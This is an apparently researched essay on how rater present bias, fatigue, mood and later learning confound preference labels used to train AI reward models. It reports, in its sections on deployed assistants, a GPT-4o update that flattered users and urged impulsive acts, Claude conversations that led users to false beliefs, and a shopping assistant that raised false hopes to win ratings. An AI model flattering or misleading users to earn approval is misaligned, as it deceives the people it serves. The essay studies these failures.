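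In practice, the student would probably remember his earlier label, which would make his labels agree more often whatever the cause. The developer would also need many repeats for each pair of answers, but raters compare only a small fraction of the possible pairs even once. A changing β would also produce the same extra agreement as changing effort.

Another way to learn more is to offer raters three answers and ask for their favourite. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights differ between raters. If each rater labels only one pair, labels from even infinitely many raters may not be enough to determine the mix of weights. In their proof, half the raters have exactly the opposite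 weights to the other half, so every pair of answers splits the raters evenly, however strong their preferences are.

When raters choose among three answers at once, opposite preferences no longer cancel out. Suppose that hints, an outline and a full draft differ in equal steps in how much text they supply. Half the raters gain 2 from each step towards more text, and the other half lose 2. Raters split evenly on every pair, as they would if everyone were indifferent. But when they choose among all three, only 12 percent pick the outline, compared with 33 percent if everyone were indifferent.

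Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and others about consumer choice. The theorem requires that the answers vary enough in every feature, and that the answers a rater sees are unrelated to the rater's type. The second condition might fail for states, since a tired student may send different prompts from a rested one and get different answers.

In a simulation, Chidambaram and colleagues gave two groups of raters exactly opposite personalities and collected one label from each rater. A method that looked for hidden groups predicted the two groups' choices correctly 52 and 55 percent of the time when it learned from pairs, and 58 percent of the time for both when it learned from three-way choices. When the groups were known and data was plentiful, accuracy was 76 and 77 percent. For a third group, whose personality had no opposite, three-way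 choices did slightly worse than pairs. A result that guarantees identification with unlimited data may therefore improve predictions only slightly with a realistic amount.

Many pairwise labels from one person can also identify that person's weights if the comparisons are varied enough. The number of labels required grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has very many features. The person's state would also change while they worked through the comparisons.

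Even with a complete list of rater types, the developer would not know why the types differ. Suppose she finds that some raters give later learning a weight of 0.6 relative to effort saved now. They may be present-biased, or they may value learning less than others do. To tell which, she would still need something like advance labels.

If she knows the types or states, she can at least recover average utility. Shirali and colleagues propose a method that collects a label from every type on each comparison and keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose the student whose effort varies labels each pair once when calm and once when tired. He chooses finished text both times in 33 percent of comparisons and hints both times in 8 percent. The odds are about 4 to 1, and their logarithm is 1.38, the sum of the two differences −0.5 and 1.88. Half of that is 0.69, the correct average.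 The method discards the 59 percent of comparisons on which his calm and tired labels disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method of this kind that recovers the average has to discard such disagreements. They suggest instead training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

A developer without such labels can still look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed a reward model that gives each answer an average and a spread instead of a single score. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers, half of which recorded the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. The data didn't show which criterion applied to each comparison. The answers themselves explained 89 percent of the variation in utility when all comparisons were about helpfulness, 77 percent when all were about harmlessness, and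 53 percent when the two were mixed.

This does not contradict the results on anonymous labels, because the method compares each answer with many others and assumes that utilities follow a bell curve. From a wide spread for finished text, the developer could infer that something hidden affects the labels, but not whether it was fatigue, a changing β or a difference between people.

### Learning from sequences of actions

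An assistant can also learn from what people do over time, without asking them to compare anything. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions and infers the rewards that would explain them. A sequence of actions seems more promising than a single label because it can include both making a plan and abandoning it.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difficulty with a gym. Someone can buy a membership, which costs him 1, or go home, which is worth 0. If he buys it, he can exercise in the next period at a cost of 16 and enjoy a benefit of 30 in the period after that, or he can go home. He discounts hyperbolically, so a reward t periods away gets the weight 1/(1 + t), which gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, buying and exercising is worth

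−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

This beats going home. Once he has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and he would rather go home. (A β of 0.5 with a δ of 1 would produce the same reversal.)

Skalse and Abate define three policies, or rules for acting, for dealing with the conflict. A resolute person sticks to his initial preferences, so he buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys it but then goes home, and a sophisticated person never buys it.

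Suppose an observer knows the person's exact discount function and that he is naive. She sees him buy the membership and go home. The rewards above explain this, but so do others. Perhaps he enjoys buying the membership (a reward of 1), dislikes exercising (a reward of -1), and gets no benefit from exercise afterwards. Then buying is worth 1 more to him than going home at the start, and exercising is worth 1 less than going home at the gym, as before. Even if he sometimes chose at random, he would do so equally often under both sets of rewards.

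Without the discounting, the two sets of rewards lead to different advice. Under the original rewards, he should buy the membership and exercise, for a total of −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, while under the alternative rewards he should buy it and go home. An assistant meant to help him act as he would without present bias could not determine whether to push him to exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is typical. They consider any two discount functions that give the next period different weights relative to the present one. In almost any environment where every sequence of actions ends after a limited number of steps, for every set of rewards there is another that leads to the same behaviour under one discount function but different behaviour under the other. This holds for noisy versions of all three policies, even with unlimited data. Economists who judge welfare by setting β to 1 are switching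 discount functions, so they cannot infer the rewards they need from behaviour in a single environment.

The theorem allows any rewards, including odd ones such as pleasure in paying for things, and it applies to one environment at a time. Skalse and Abate mention work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch on reducing the ambiguity by combining several environments, although that work assumes ordinary discounting. In the gym example, someone could offer the person the benefit of exercise by itself, for a price. He would pay a lot for it under the original rewards and nothing under the alternative.

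### Inferring goals and biases together

The observer at the gym knew how the person discounted and that he was naive. Usually an observer has to infer a person's biases along with his goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

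Suppose the student always chooses finished text over hints. He may want finished text and choose well, want hints and always choose the opposite of what he wants, or want nothing in particular and pick finished text out of habit. Watching him in more situations does not help, because each account can be extended to cover whatever he does next. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without assumptions about the planner, whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

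Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this approach fails here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. "He wants to do whatever he does" adds almost nothing to that minimum, whereas a realistic account of someone's goals and biases adds a lot. Reversing both the goals and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the account in which the student wants the opposite of what he chooses is about as simple as the sensible one. Program length depends on the programming language, and they present this part as an argument about reasonable languages, not a complete proof.

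They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward function or the planner, which she cannot derive from behaviour. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A standard reward model also contains one, because it treats each label as the rater's true preference plus random error. This rules out the perverse accounts, but it also assumes that β is 1 and that the rater's state does not matter.

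The assumptions need not be strong. If the observer at the gym assumes that buying the membership is worth exactly its cost, −1, and that going home is worth 0, she can rule out that he enjoys paying. If she also knows how noisy his choices are, she can infer from their frequencies that he values buying 1 more than going home at the start, and exercising 1 less than going home once he is at the gym. Only one pair of values then fits, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit. She still has to know his discount function and that he is naive.

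*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had already taken this approach, using programs that infer a person's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut shop she passes. A constant preference for either place explains her route poorly. The route makes sense if she is naive and did not foresee that she would give in once the shop was near. A sophisticated person with similar preferences would foresee the temptation and have a reason to avoid that street. Because the program considers a limited set of preferences and planners, it can infer both the preferences and the planner from behaviour like Alice's.

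Whether this separates present bias from state-dependent preferences depends on which hypotheses the program includes. Alice may have grown hungrier on the way, or the smell of the shop may have changed what she wanted. If the hypotheses cover only people with fixed tastes, the program will attribute her detour to naive discounting. If they also allow for hunger, the program needs data on when she last ate, or an observation of her walking the same route after a meal.

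## What is known about raters' states, and what labels would have to record

The program for explaining Alice's detour uses the behavior of someone who will eat the donut, whereas a paid rater does not use the answer he picks. Present bias about the answer's consequences therefore has little effect on his choice, but his state can still affect it. For example, a terse reply might seem efficient to a rested rater and rude to an irritable one.

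The rater's own effort is different, because he bears it as he works. Suppose that checking two answers properly takes effort equivalent to 2, and that the better chance of keeping his contract is worth 2.5 to him later. If his β is 1, he checks them. If his β is 0.7, the later benefit counts as only 1.75, so he skims and picks whichever answer is quicker to judge. A tired rater with a β of 1 would also skim if the effort of checking were equivalent to 3. Present bias and fatigue are therefore hard to tell apart in paid labelling too, although here they affect how carefully the rater reads.

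Raters' reading patterns seem to be related to whether they agree. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, and going back and forth between the two answers at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. The reading patterns may not cause the agreement or disagreement, since a close comparison can make people both hesitate and disagree.

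A user who rates an answer to her own question is more like a buyer:

| | Purchase | Label by a paid rater | Label by a user on her own question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | The buyer lives with the product | Someone else receives the answer | She may act on the answer |
| Stakes | Her money and her use of the product | Pay and future work | Her own task |
| Price | Recorded | None | Usually none |
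| Timing | Usually dated, so a researcher can look up the weather or payday | Often dated, but the rater's state is seldom known | Often dated, close to the moment of need |
| Repetition | Returns and repeat orders | The same rater seldom sees a pair twice | The same user seldom sees a pair twice |

### How often raters repeat their own labels

If a rater's state matters, the same person should sometimes label the same pair differently at different times. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers paid people to compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74 percent where they had first called one answer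 much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better, although with so few comparisons the gap could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the remaining 32 percent may be ties rather than reversals.

Leaving ties aside, 68 percent is what one would expect from a rater whose preference never changes but who picks the answer she likes better only 80 percent of the time:

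0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

It is also what we would expect from a rater who never makes a mistake but whose state reverses her preference one day in five. To tell these two raters apart, as with the two students, a developer would need both labels from the same day.

People may be more consistent when they describe answers than when they say which they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. The two overall scores matched in 16 of 24 cases and never differed by more than one point. The sample is tiny, and staying within one point on a scale is easier than preferring the same answer twice.

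A changed label may also mean that the rater had no preference to begin with. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, for people who had given the same answer different scores. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and by 35 on average. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning responses from people who have no opinion on the matter, and 14 as preferences that the rater had constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

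These shares do not show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases mainly by content, without knowing the raters' states. If the rater who marked down the neutral reply was in a worse mood that day, the case would look the same.

In a second dataset, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, and the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise. But part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may arise simply because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.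 This is consistent with a large role for passing states, but the data include no measure of them.

Raters may not remember what they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page asking for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. They did not object in 91 percent of these cases, and many praised the answer they had rejected. This suggests that many raters hold only weak preferences about unfamiliar text, which would make those preferences easy for a passing state to change. The experiment does not show that raters would have chosen differently at another time, because Wu switched the answers.

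Wu then trained reward models on labels with a known share of errors. Reversing a random 10 percent of the labels lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitors accuracy would probably not notice. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16 percent of labels were wrong for a small model, and 33 percent for a larger one. Reversing the labels on the closest 30 percent of comparisons nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the clearest 30 percent left it largely intact. If fatigue or mood mostly changes labels on close comparisons, its effect on a reward model could be larger than the number of affected labels suggests.

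### Drift during a session

Image labelling makes drift easier to see because each image has a correct answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows people who each labelled 200 consecutive images. They were right 94.9 percent of the time on average, but some people's accuracy changed considerably. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, failing four of ten attention checks. Another improved at the start, declined in the second half and partly recovered, while passing eight of the ten checks. The researchers picked out these people because they drifted, so their results are weak evidence about the typical rater, but the second case suggests that attention checks can miss a gradual decline.

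Preference labels have no correct answer, so researchers usually measure whether raters agree with one another. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) recorded the time of every label while three students judged whether about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, were positive, negative or neutral. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would give. Two of the students also gave longer or more frequent runs of the same label as the work went on, which might mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

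Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could other factors. Haste alone does not explain it, because the students sped up early, while agreement was still high. The later batches overlapped with deadlines and exam preparation, and the students spread them over more days. When all three labelled a tweet within the same minute, their agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues therefore recommend attention to scheduling. However, students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may well have been sitting together, and they could have talked. Agreement also cannot reveal a state that all the raters share, since the three students could have kept agreeing perfectly even if exams had made them all read tweets more negatively.

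These studies infer fatigue from behaviour rather than measuring it. Some proposals assume the size of its effect. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, proposes assigning each item to a rater partly by mood and fatigue, and finds that this reduces errors. But she simulated the raters and assumed that fatigue worsens their performance by 2 or 4 percent, so the result cannot show how much fatigue affects real people.

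### Judges and meal breaks

Parole hearings show how easily one can mistake the effects of case order for the effects of a judge's state. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65 percent after a meal break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down, so they increasingly choose the easier option of refusing the request and leaving things as they are.

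But the cases at the end of a session may differ from those at the start. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) reports that Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners are also less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they accounted for legal representation.

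Glöckner added a subtler problem. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge who wants to eat on time might avoid starting a case that looks long. He simulated a judge who never gets tired and never makes a mistake, but who ends a session if the next case would run over. With five minutes left, only 12 percent of the cases that deserve a favourable ruling still fit, compared with 46 percent of the others. Favourable cases make up 36 percent of the total, but among those that still fit they make up

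(0.36 × 0.12)/(0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

The simulated decline was about as steep as the real one. The simulation assumes that the judge has some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges did not know the details in advance. When Glöckner removed this assumption, he still got a drop of roughly 15 percent after leaving out the last 5 percent of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done, and letting successive rulings resemble each other slightly.

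*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analyses 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting, without leaving out the last cases. Two of its authors also worked on the original study. The chance of parole fell from about 60 percent to about 30 percent over a session, less than half the original drop. The decline remained among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and there was little sign that judges' planning of their sessions was the main cause. The order of cases therefore probably has some effect, but the data do not show whether it comes from fatigue, hunger or mood.

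Labelling records could mislead a developer in the same way. If raters skip long comparisons near the end of a shift, the pairs they label late will differ from those they label early, and the labels would change even if the raters did not. A platform can prevent this by choosing the order itself. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of bank credit officers, for example, an electronic workflow system set the order of decisions, and the officers could not influence it.

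### A shift that many raters share

The studies of repeated labels and drift mostly concern individual raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are more worried about states that many raters share, whose effects do not average out. They define a rater state shift as a systematic change in raters' states that working conditions produce and sustain over time. Their main example is distress. A rater who spends weeks reading about abuse and suicide might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that suggest a way forward.

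Suppose that raters would normally prefer the comforting answer with probability p₀, and that a fraction f of labels come from raters whose state raises this probability by δ. Over all labels, the probability is then

p₀ + f × δ

If a fifth of labels come from raters whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a given answer, an answer that would have won 50 percent of comparisons wins 53 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives it a score lead of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would only make the estimate of the 53 percent more precise.

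The shift can persist even if raters do not influence each other. If raters who share an employer or a schedule tend to be in the same state, their labels also carry less information than the same number of independent labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters who provide one label each and work in groups of 200. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels are only as informative as 1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48, independent ones. This correlation makes the shift harder to detect but does not change its average size.

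Training can then enlarge the advantage. Developers usually penalize the assistant for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealized case, a reward lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 1 the odds rise by 13 percent, and at λ = 0.1 they more than triple. Checking the reward model against fresh labels would not reveal the problem if those labels came from raters in the same state.

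All of this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the figures for f, δ and the correlation as illustrations, and nobody has measured them for preference labels. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and public sources do not show whether the same workers also compare chatbot answers. Present bias could shift labels just as persistently if most raters wanted to save effort, so we could not tell what caused a lead of 0.12 just by finding one.

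Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for traces of the shift in what assistants write. Their audit uses 200 prompts, with 50 each about trauma, about loneliness, on neutral questions, and on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. For each prompt, the auditor collects at least five answers from every model and measures features such as how early the answer affirms the user's feelings and how much it affirms them before suggesting help. If distressed raters caused the pattern, it should be strongest for prompts about distress, whereas a general preference for warmth should affect all the prompts about equally.

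The audit could detect such a pattern but not explain it, because a company might have deliberately trained its assistant to comfort distressed people. The planned pilot study, which compares three training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B, tests only whether the measurements work. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged comparisons used in Tulu's preference training, so any pattern in Tulu might have come from GPT-4o. Testing the hypothesis directly would require companies' records of what each rater had read and how their labels changed, or an experiment that puts raters under stress, which would need ethical review.

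### Labels that could separate the explanations

A developer could have raters label the same pair when they are in different states, for instance at the start of one shift and the end of another, with the order randomized. This would rule out differences between raters, or between early and late pairs, as explanations for a change in label. A constant β would also affect both labels equally, as long as checking the answers took the same effort each time. Repeating some pairs within a single session would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Wu's results suggest that many raters would not recognize their earlier choice, and reversing the order of the answers would make recognition less likely.

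The design does not show why the rater's state matters. Fatigue could change what he values, lower his β or make him careless. His beliefs might also change between sessions. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people's labels depend on how capable they think the system is. In one of their examples, a rater compares a short drive along a cliff edge with a longer, safer route. Which one he should prefer depends on whether the car can be trusted to steer well.

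Separating labels by the rater's state also makes the test much cheaper. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, the shift is 15 percentage points among affected raters but only 3 in the pooled labels. A developer needs about 170 independent labels in each state to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 percent, but about 4,350 in each of two groups to detect a rise from 50 to 53 percent. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars or more per human label, the smaller test would cost at least about $340 and the larger one at least about $8,700. Both would need more labels in practice, because labels from the same rater are not independent.

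Recording the time and the rater's state is easier still. A platform could store when each label was given, how long the rater had been working and when their last break ended, and it could ask about sleep or mood once per session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that timestamps often exist already but that reliable rater identities are less common. Without identities, a developer cannot tell whether the same raters changed during the day or different raters worked in the evening. These records alone rule out few explanations, as the parole hearings show, but they become much more useful if the platform assigns pairs at random. The main problems are privacy and trust, since workers may not want an employer to know how tired they are and may not answer honestly.

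Advance judgements, like the labels the student gave at breakfast, test for present bias more directly. If he already prefers finished text in the morning, present bias cannot be the only reason he chooses it at night. If he switches from hints to finished text, the cause may be present bias or a change in his circumstances during the day. Advance judgements work only for requests that users can foresee, because the developer would have to prepare answers hours before anyone needed them.

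A paid rater has no answer to receive later, but he can state his criteria before he chooses, as Wu suggests. Suppose a rested rater says accuracy should outweigh friendliness, but at the end of a long shift he prefers a friendly answer with an obvious error. His label conflicts with his own standard, which makes it less likely that his considered values changed. He may still have been tired or unwilling to check the answer. Writing down criteria also takes time that the developer has to pay for.

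The most informative labels would record how much money, due in a month, the student would give up to get one answer instead of the other. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 to him when it arrives. The two versions of him whose labels gave the same reward model would then report different amounts. The present-biased student would pay 50 cents for hints at breakfast and 83 cents for finished text at night. The student whose effort varies would pay 50 cents for hints on calm nights and $1.88 for finished text on tired ones. Net of what he would pay for hints, he would pay an average of 69 cents for finished text, which is also what he would offer at breakfast if he did not know which kind of night to expect.

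Prices would therefore separate present bias from correctly expected changes in effort, provided the value of later money stays the same between breakfast and night. As in the transcription example, they would not fully separate present bias from projection bias. The developer would have to make real payments on some comparisons to get honest prices, and many users would find it tedious to price the difference between two paragraphs. A paid rater could meaningfully price only his own work, such as the extra pay he would want for checking one more pair at the end of his shift. Asking him in the morning and again that evening could reveal present bias about the effort of labelling, but not about the answers he compares.

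## What users' ratings of deployed assistants show

Few users would put a price on the difference between two answers, but many will press a thumbs-up button. Some researchers also ask users for a second rating after they have acted on an answer or used an assistant for weeks. A lower second rating looks like present bias, since the answer was pleasant at the time and its bad effects came later. But the user may have been in a different state when she first rated the answer, or she may have since learned that it was worse than it looked.

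### Learning as a third explanation

Suppose the student with the essay rates the finished text above the hints at 11 p.m., but says a week later that he should have taken the hints. Present bias could explain the change. With a β of 0.6, as in the earlier example, the learning he loses (worth 2.5) counts as only 1.5 that night, less than the effort he saves (worth 2). When he looks back, he weighs both equally, and the lost learning is greater. Tiredness could also explain the change, if he has forgotten how exhausted he was.

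A student who was wide awake and has a β of 1 might change his mind too. Suppose he expects to lose learning worth 1.5, so he thinks the text is better by 0.5. Then his teacher questions him about the essay and he can't answer, so the loss turns out to be 2.5. He now thinks the text was worse by 0.5, although his tastes and patience haven't changed.

The two ratings are the same in each case, but a third rating, given at breakfast, would help:

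| Why he changes his mind | At breakfast | At 11 p.m. | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Hints | Finished text | Hints |
| Tiredness that he did not foresee and later forgets | Hints | Finished text | Hints |
| He learns afterwards that the text cost him more than he expected | Finished text | Finished text | Hints |

The student who learns something only afterwards knows no more at 11 p.m. than at breakfast, so he gives the same answer both times. This test can fail if he learns something during the day, or if he foresees his tiredness but later forgets it. It also doesn't distinguish present bias from unforeseen tiredness, which are in the first two rows.

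The later rating has problems too. The β formula describes how people weigh the future but not the past. By the time the teacher asks her questions, the student's relief is a week old and his embarrassment is fresh, so he may judge his earlier choice too harshly.

Good and bad surprises do not cancel out over many users if the answers were selected for looking good, so learning what the answers are worth can lower the average rating. Suppose two answers are both worth 5, and each independently looks 1 better or 1 worse than it is, with equal probability. A user who picks the better-looking one gets an answer that looks worth 5.5 on average but is worth 5. Training an assistant on such picks repeats this selection many times, so its users may be disappointed on average even if they have no bias about time.

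### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for the tendency to please or agree with users too readily.

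OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and does not say how much the thumbs data contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

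Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, though none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI decided to release the model because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI now says it will block a model's launch over problems with its behaviour even if trial users like the model. It is also adding tests for sycophancy and giving more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

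The phrase "short-term feedback" suggests present bias, but OpenAI's account includes no later ratings from the users who had liked the update. Some may have wanted agreement only while they were angry. Others may have thought the praise was sincere until they noticed that the assistant praised every idea. The users who objected after the release may also be different people from those who liked the update in the trial.

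OpenAI could have asked the trial users in advance whether they wanted an assistant to agree with them or challenge them when they were upset. If many had asked to be challenged but then given a thumbs-up to agreement, present bias or a change of state would be a more likely explanation than learning, since they would have learned that the agreement was empty only after rating it. If they had asked for agreement, enjoyed it and then tired of it, learning would be the more natural explanation.

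### Ratings of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation with Anthropic's assistant Claude leads people to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Their main sample was 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one graded the risk in the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human's.

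Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of risk. Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that the risk had become real. The share of thumbs-ups was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own, but it was still above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

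Anthropic's summary describes this as a gap between how users see these exchanges in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. However, the comparison is between different conversations, and no user rated the same answer twice. The signs of a harmful action also often included regret, as when users said "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted for them. Searching for conversations that express regret will turn up low ratings whatever caused the regret, and would miss users who sent such a message and were happy with the result.

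A woman who is furious with her partner might send him a message that Claude wrote and later regret it. She may have given too little weight to the relationship because the relief of hitting back was immediate. She may regret the message because she has since calmed down. Or she may have learned from his reply that it was a mistake. If she had already said, while calm, that she didn't want Claude to write such messages during a quarrel, the third explanation would be less likely.

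The exception for false beliefs fits the learning explanation better than the other two. Some of these users had lost money or damaged relationships, yet most still held the belief. If they had known about these harms beforehand and given them too little weight, they would probably have complained once the harms occurred. But the evidence is weak, because some users may have given their rating before anything went wrong. A case could also count as a false belief without any sign of regret, which could by itself explain why the ratings stayed high.

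Users' approval in the moment does not necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one with the highest score. This hardly changed how often the answers were disempowering, so the reward model neither reproduced the preference for such answers seen in the thumbs data nor corrected for it.

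### Telling users how it turned out

Users who rate advice as soon as they get it have to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such ratings rewards an assistant for raising false hopes. They propose showing users a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. Even an inaccurate simulation can help if it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user, because the assistant then gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is.

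They trained two versions of a shopping assistant on comparisons made by another AI model playing the customer. For one version, this model judged the conversation as soon as it ended. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had the resolution it needed.

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products met it. They decided whether to buy and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

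| Feedback used in training | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two assistants received equally good immediate ratings, but customers of the second had better outcomes. They averaged 0.43, compared with −0.16 for customers of the first, on a scale where −1 is a purchase that fails the requirement, 0 is no purchase and 1 is the cheapest suitable product.

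Present bias and changes of state can hardly explain the drop of 1.09 points for the first assistant, because participants gave both ratings in the same sitting and never had to use the television. Instead, buyers had learned something new about their purchase before the second rating. An advance rating would probably have matched the immediate one, since participants wanted a product that met their requirement and believed they were getting it. A similar drop in the ratings of a deployed assistant would therefore be poor evidence of present bias.

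Simulated outcomes would help only one of the two students who come to regret the finished text. The student who expects to lose learning worth 1.5 would see that the loss is 2.5 and choose the hints, provided he believed the simulation. The present-biased student already knows how large the loss is but gives it too little weight, so he would still choose the text. This suggests that the method could also rule out ignorance of an answer's consequences as the reason a user prefers it, if the user still prefers it after seeing them accurately described. Liang and colleagues did not test this use.

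### Weeks with the same assistant

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest of the randomized trials, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme it joked, claimed feelings and took a friendly interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. Participants rated the model on scales from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

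In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had slowly fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions had risen. Helpfulness ratings did not differ overall between the two, and the comparison stayed stable over the month.

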